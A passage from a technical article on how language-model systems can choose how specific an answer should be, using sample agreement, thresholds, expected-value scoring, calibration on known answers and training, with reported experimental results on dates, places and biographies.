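3. Label the graded answer at each level as right, wrong or silent. If the truth is 1 October 1998, "5 March 1998" is right about the year and wrong about the month, while "1998" is right about the year and silent about the rest.
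4. Grade the same answers again with the "mean the same" prompt.
5. Compute the AUROC of every measure at each level and under the old prompt. At the finer levels, do this once without the silent answers, to test whether the measure detects false details, and once with them counted as failures, for users who need the detail.
6. Run the four versions of EVSE suggested earlier, which keep or drop the one-way entailments and the leftover probability. To remove the entailments, treat nested groups as separate possibilities. To remove the leftover probability, rescale the remaining masses to sum to one.

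The experiment needs more questions than usual. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used 500 questions per combination of model and dataset, which gave their AUROCs margins of error of about 2.5 points, more than the average gain they were measuring. About 3,000 questions would reduce the margin to one point, and comparing the measures on the same questions would further improve the precision of the estimated differences.

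People should also check the labels and report their error rate separately for answers that are vaguer than the reference, more specific, equivalent, or in conflict with it. Ellinger and Groh's automatic judge agreed well with human labels (on 92.7% of 96 answers), but an overall figure can hide a high error rate on vague answers. For GRANOLA-EQ, a baseline given the question with the name removed would show how many of the coarse answers a model could have guessed.

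If EVSE's lead over semantic entropy disappears without the leftover probability but remains without the entailments, little of the gain comes from modelling vagueness. If removing the entailments lowers the AUROC on dates and places but not on arithmetic, and this holds with labels at every level, modelling vagueness helps to predict errors. If the drop appears only under the "mean the same" prompt, the apparent benefit comes from the grading.

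## Choosing how specific an answer should be

Most users of a deployed system see its answer but not its uncertainty score. A developer can use the same ten samples to decide how specific that answer should be.

### A threshold on support

A simple rule is to return the most specific answer whose support reaches a threshold. The candidates are the sampled answers and all the coarser answers they entail, so the rule can return a year even if every sample gives a full date. In the date example, "1 October 1998" has support 0.4, "October 1998" 0.5, "1998" 0.9 and "in the 1990s" 1. The rule returns "1998" at a threshold of 0.8, "October 1998" at 0.5 and "in the 1990s" at 0.95.

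The threshold should be above one half so that two conflicting answers cannot both pass. No sample can entail both, so their supports add up to at most 1. In the two-dates example, both dates pass at a threshold of 0.4, with no reason to prefer either. Any higher threshold returns "1998".

Support only roughly indicates the probability that an answer is true. If eight of ten samples entail an answer, the share over many more samples could plausibly be from 0.44 to 0.97. Support also understates the probability that the day is correct if some samples left it out only to be brief, so a developer who needs the day should ask for the full date from the start.

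#### Origins in image classification

The idea comes from image classification. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, wanted a classifier that would report "mammal" when it could not tell the species. They added up the probabilities of all the species in a category to get the probability of the category. One of the baselines they tested was the threshold rule above, with these probabilities in place of support. Their own method instead picks the category $v$ with the highest value of

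$$(r_v + \lambda)\,P(v),$$

where $r_v$ is the content of the category in bits. At $\lambda = 0$, the method maximises the expected amount of correct information. As $\lambda$ grows, probability matters more, until the classifier calls almost everything an "entity". A search then finds the $\lambda$ that gives the accuracy the user asked for. A threshold treats probabilities of 0.81 and 0.99 alike, but this formula gives credit for the difference.

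Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, show why a coarse answer can be useful. Suppose a classifier of brain scans assigns each of three malignant tumour types a probability of 0.33. If it can only name a type or abstain, it has to abstain, even though it assigns a 99% probability to the tumour being malignant.

They also propose a different way to apply the threshold, called climbing, which starts from the most probable specific answer and removes detail until the answer meets the threshold. Suppose four of ten samples are "1 October 1998" and the other six are six different days in 1999. With a threshold of 0.4, climbing and the support rule both return "1 October 1998". With a threshold of 0.55, the support rule returns "1999", while climbing returns "in the 1990s". If the launch was on 1 October 1998, raising the threshold has turned the support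 rule's correct answer into a wrong one. Climbing can't do this, because it only removes detail from the same answer. It also usually did better in tests on more than 1,000 image classifiers. For one of them, a threshold of 0.77 cut the error rate from 13% to 4% and kept 80% of the information.

Such rules are still in use. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) describes an insect classifier that falls back to a coarser level when its confidence is below 0.6.

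### When a more specific answer is worth the risk

A threshold also ignores how much the extra detail is worth. Ellinger and Groh's scale for dates, which gives 0.54 for a correct year, 1 for a correct day, −1 for an error and 0 for no answer, makes it possible to work this out. If an answer has probability $P$ of being true and is worth $G$ when true, its expected value is

$$P\,G - (1-P) = P\,(1+G) - 1.$$

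Picking the answer with the highest expected value is therefore the same as using Deng and colleagues' formula with $\lambda = 1$ and content rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the year is 90% certain. Its expected value is $0.9 \times 1.54 - 1$, or about 0.39. A day with probability $P$ has an expected value of $2P - 1$, so it is a better answer than the year only if $P$ is above about 69%. The table gives the corresponding figures for other levels.

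| Answer | Value if correct | Probability needed to beat "I don't know" | Probability needed to beat a year that is 90% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | 85% | never better |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% | never better |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% | |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% | 80% |
| Day | 1.00 | 50% | 69% |

If we use support as the probability in the date example, the best answer is "1998", with "in the 1990s" close behind at 0.36. A threshold of 0.8 also gives "1998". The two methods would disagree if the day had a probability of 0.7 and the year 0.9, because the day would fall below the threshold but have a slightly higher expected value than the year.

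The 69% threshold depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, the day would be worth giving if it were more than 49% likely to be correct. With a penalty of 5, the threshold is 83%. It never rises above 90%, however large the penalty, because the year also has a 10% chance of being wrong.

How specific an answer should be also depends on the user. For someone filling in a form that requires a full date, a correct year is useless, so the system should give the full date if it is more than 50% certain of it and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Someone who only wants the year gains nothing from the day, so the system should never risk giving it. Philosophical accounts of good guesses let the guesser decide how to weigh specificity against the chance of being wrong, but a developer has to base that decision on how people use the answers.

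### Merging the samples with a language model

Both methods need a list of coarser answers, which a program can build for dates but not for a question such as who wrote a certain book. Yona and colleagues use a language model for this step in DRAG (decoding with response aggregation). They sample several answers and prompt the model to replace them with the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or with "IDK" if the answers have nothing meaningful in common.

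For example, ChatGPT's sampled answers for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so all three are wrong, but merging them gives "1958", which is right.

By default, PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, was wrong on 50% of the questions in GRANOLA-EQ, the set that lists correct answers at several levels of detail. Both DRAG and a prompt that allowed the model to say "IDK" reduced this to between 35% and 37%. The prompt did so mainly by making the model decline 20% of the questions. DRAG declined only 7%, and 20% of its answers were correct but coarse, compared with 5% under the prompt. DRAG also lost some detail that the model had right. By subtraction, the share of answers that matched the most specific reference answer fell from roughly 45% to 37%.

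A weakness of DRAG is that it requires an answer consistent with every sample, which amounts to a support threshold of 1. In the date example, the single "1999" would force it to answer "in the 1990s". Drawing more samples makes this worse. If a model gives the right year 95% of the time, the chance that every sample gives that year is 60% with ten samples but only 36% with 20. With a threshold of 0.8, drawing more samples would instead make the method answer "1998" more reliably. In practice, a language model may ignore an outlier, but no one has specified how many it may ignore.

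### Setting the threshold from known answers

Samples can agree on a mistake, so a threshold of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the answers will be right. To find out what share is right at a given threshold, a developer has to test it on questions with known answers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method based on this step.

1. Draw 100 answers to each question. They used Llama 3 8B.
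2. Prompt a language model to list the distinct answers, and count how many samples match each.
3. Start with the most common answer and add others in order of similarity. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, for example, 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 is more common. This gives a series of sets, each inside the next.
4. Prompt GPT-4o to write a vaguer claim for each set that covers all the answers in it and excludes the rest.
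5. On questions with known answers, find how large a share of the samples a set must contain for its claim to be accurate enough, then use that threshold on new questions.

The fourth step does not need a hierarchy, since the model can describe any set of answers. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the answer broadened from Kyiv to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine. The prompt presents each set as the belief of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o often left out answers it could identify as false, so its claim no longer covered the whole set.

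The last step uses a statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the user's limit, and keeps only thresholds for which the known answers are strong evidence against that hypothesis. This guarantees that, with high probability, the average error rate on new questions stays within the limit. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions, using half of each for calibration and half for testing. Accuracy on the test half was within the guaranteed range. On the harder set, it was close to the lower end, so the method did not make answers much vaguer than necessary. Prompting the model to be less specific worked much worse, because the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever accuracy the researchers asked for.

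The guarantee applies to average accuracy, not to any single answer. An average of 80% could come from 95% accuracy on two thirds of the questions and 50% on the rest. The guarantee also holds only if new questions are like the calibration questions, so a threshold set on trivia may not work for medical questions.

It also doesn't cover how informative the answers are. Jiang and colleagues changed the grading prompt so that it would not penalise vague answers, and it now accepts "Something" when the reference is "Lion" and "Somebody wrote it" as the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A system that always answered "something" could pass. Their method starts from the most common answer, which works against this, but some rewrites are still of little use. They also trained a model on the rewritten claims and tried it on a claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. It gave the year 1994 when they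 asked for moderate confidence, but when they asked for higher confidence it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This gives a user almost no information, though they might take it as a clue.

### Coarsening single claims in long texts

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and making the whole text vaguer because one date is doubtful would discard much that is correct. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore applies the idea to each claim separately. In its method, Selective Abstraction, the model splits its text into single claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and scores those too. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version passes. The model then writes a new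 text from the remaining claims. The method uses stated confidence instead of support, so it does not need repeated samples.

In one example, Qwen3-30B wrote a text about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign. At a threshold of 90%, "17 million participants worldwide" became "a large number of participants", and "1.1 million videos" became "more than one million videos". The share of claims without support in Wikipedia fell from 55% to 35%, and the text kept 67% of its information. At 95%, the unsupported share fell to 26%, but the text kept only 49% of its information and included vague statements such as "Oprah participated in an event".

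Goren and colleagues measure how much information a claim carries by estimating how many entities in Wikidata fit it. Of the about 12.4 million people listed there, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. A claim's score is again its content in bits divided by the maximum possible, which gives a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

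The experiments compared Selective Abstraction mainly with deleting uncertain claims, using five models, 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Each method's score was the area under a curve plotting the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. These percentages are relative reductions in the area, not the share of claims that changed from false to true.

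Most of the benefit seems to come from simply making claims vaguer, and less from scoring a series of versions. Goren and colleagues found that Selective Abstraction was only 7% to 8% better on average than telling the model to revise each uncertain claim, and very slightly worse in one of the ten combinations. Selective Abstraction did much better than a version of DRAG that merged five whole texts. At the same amount of retained information, DRAG's share of unsupported claims was 16 points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on the other questions. Whole texts differ in many ways at once, so they have much less in common than ten short answers do.

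The risk measure counts a claim as unsupported if the checking system finds no evidence for it in Wikipedia, even if the claim is true. Evidence is probably easier to find for vague claims than for specific ones, so the improvement may look somewhat larger than it is.

### Training a model to choose the level

All of these methods need extra samples or model calls for every question. Ellinger and Groh tried to avoid this by training models to give, on the first attempt, the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 earlier samples supported. If there were enough usable answers among the samples but no value had the support of 16, the training target was "I don't know". They did not check the targets against the truth, because they wanted to teach the models to report what they already produced consistently.

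They tested four models on birth and death dates and places of people who were not in the training data. For comparison, they also used a fixed level, cutting every more specific answer back to, say, the year. They chose the best fixed level for each model after seeing the test results, which gives the fixed level an advantage. The table shows the average value per answer on their scale. For places, the scale measures how many cities an answer leaves open, and a correct country is worth 0.51.

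| Model and questions | Untrained | Best fixed level | DRAG, 20 samples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
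| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Training raised the value in seven of the eight rows. Ministral's dates show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Shortening them to the year raised accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%, while training raised it only to 69.50%. But the trained model's answers had twice the average value of the year-only answers, because it still gave the day when its samples had agreed on one.

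The gains depend on agreement among the samples. When Ellinger and Groh trained the smallest model on its own single answers, rewritten in the same style, its accuracy on dates stayed at about 13%. With targets based on agreement and the same number of questions, it reached 58%.

Gemma, the largest model, is the exception. For dates, fixed coarsening did clearly better than training, and Gemma also lost a little value on places. This may be because of its training targets, which had an average value of only 0.26 on a separate set of questions about dates, compared with 0.45 for Ministral and Qwen. Even reproducing those targets perfectly would probably not have beaten the 0.30 that Gemma got from cutting dates back to the year. Targets that all 20 samples supported had an average value of 0.36, so a stricter threshold might have helped, but Ellinger and Groh did not retrain the models with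 one. They had chosen the 80% threshold in advance, and it gave the best average over all models and question types when they later compared it with three others.

Much of the gain also comes from the penalty for errors. If wrong answers were not penalized, all four models would score lower on places after training than before, and Qwen would also score lower on dates. The training mostly taught these models to avoid errors, but their answers lost some correct detail. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

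Accuracy rose by 11 to 33 percentage points on kinds of questions not used in training, such as who wrote a book or owns a company. Trained Gemma again did worse by another standard. An automatic judge comparing pairs of answers preferred untrained Gemma's in 47% of cases and trained Gemma's in 14%. In most of the cases that untrained Gemma won, it had declined to answer and the trained version had answered wrongly.

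### When the samples agree on a mistake

Every method based on agreement fails if the model makes the same mistake each time. In all 20 samples, Gemma gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. It also gave Nairobi in all 20 samples as the place where Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died, but he died in Mombasa. No threshold would have caught these errors, because all the samples agreed. "The 1890s" and "Kenya" would have been right and also had full support, but the rule selects the more specific answer when support is equal.

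Coarsening does help when the samples differ on the part that is wrong. Gemma answered that the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, but the correct date is 16 April. All 20 samples gave April 1991, but too few gave the same day, so the trained model answered "April 1991".

Calibration on known answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If answers with a support of 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, the developer can raise the threshold, but an error with a support of 1 will still pass. The developer needs information from outside the model to catch it, such as a document or a second model less likely to make the same mistake. Stated confidence has the same weakness. Goren and colleagues note that Selective Abstraction may not help if the model is confident in a false claim.

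### When the user needs the detail

A coarser answer is less likely to be wrong, but it may no longer answer the question. When Goren and colleagues had people and language models compare texts with and without Selective Abstraction, both generally preferred the texts with it. That is reassuring for readers of a biography, but it is little evidence of what someone who needs one particular date would prefer.

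A developer can set a minimum level of specificity for each kind of question. If the most specific answer that passes the threshold is less specific than this minimum, the system should ask the model again at the required level, look the answer up or pass the question to a person. In the date example, with a threshold of 0.8, the system would give "1998" to a user who asked for the year, but would ask the model again if the user wanted the full date.

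The system can also give the supported answer and the doubtful detail together. For example, "In 1998, possibly on 1 October" gives the person with the form a date to check, while separating the year, which most of the samples support, from the day, which fewer than half support. Ellinger and Groh point out that adding "probably" to a full date doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain.
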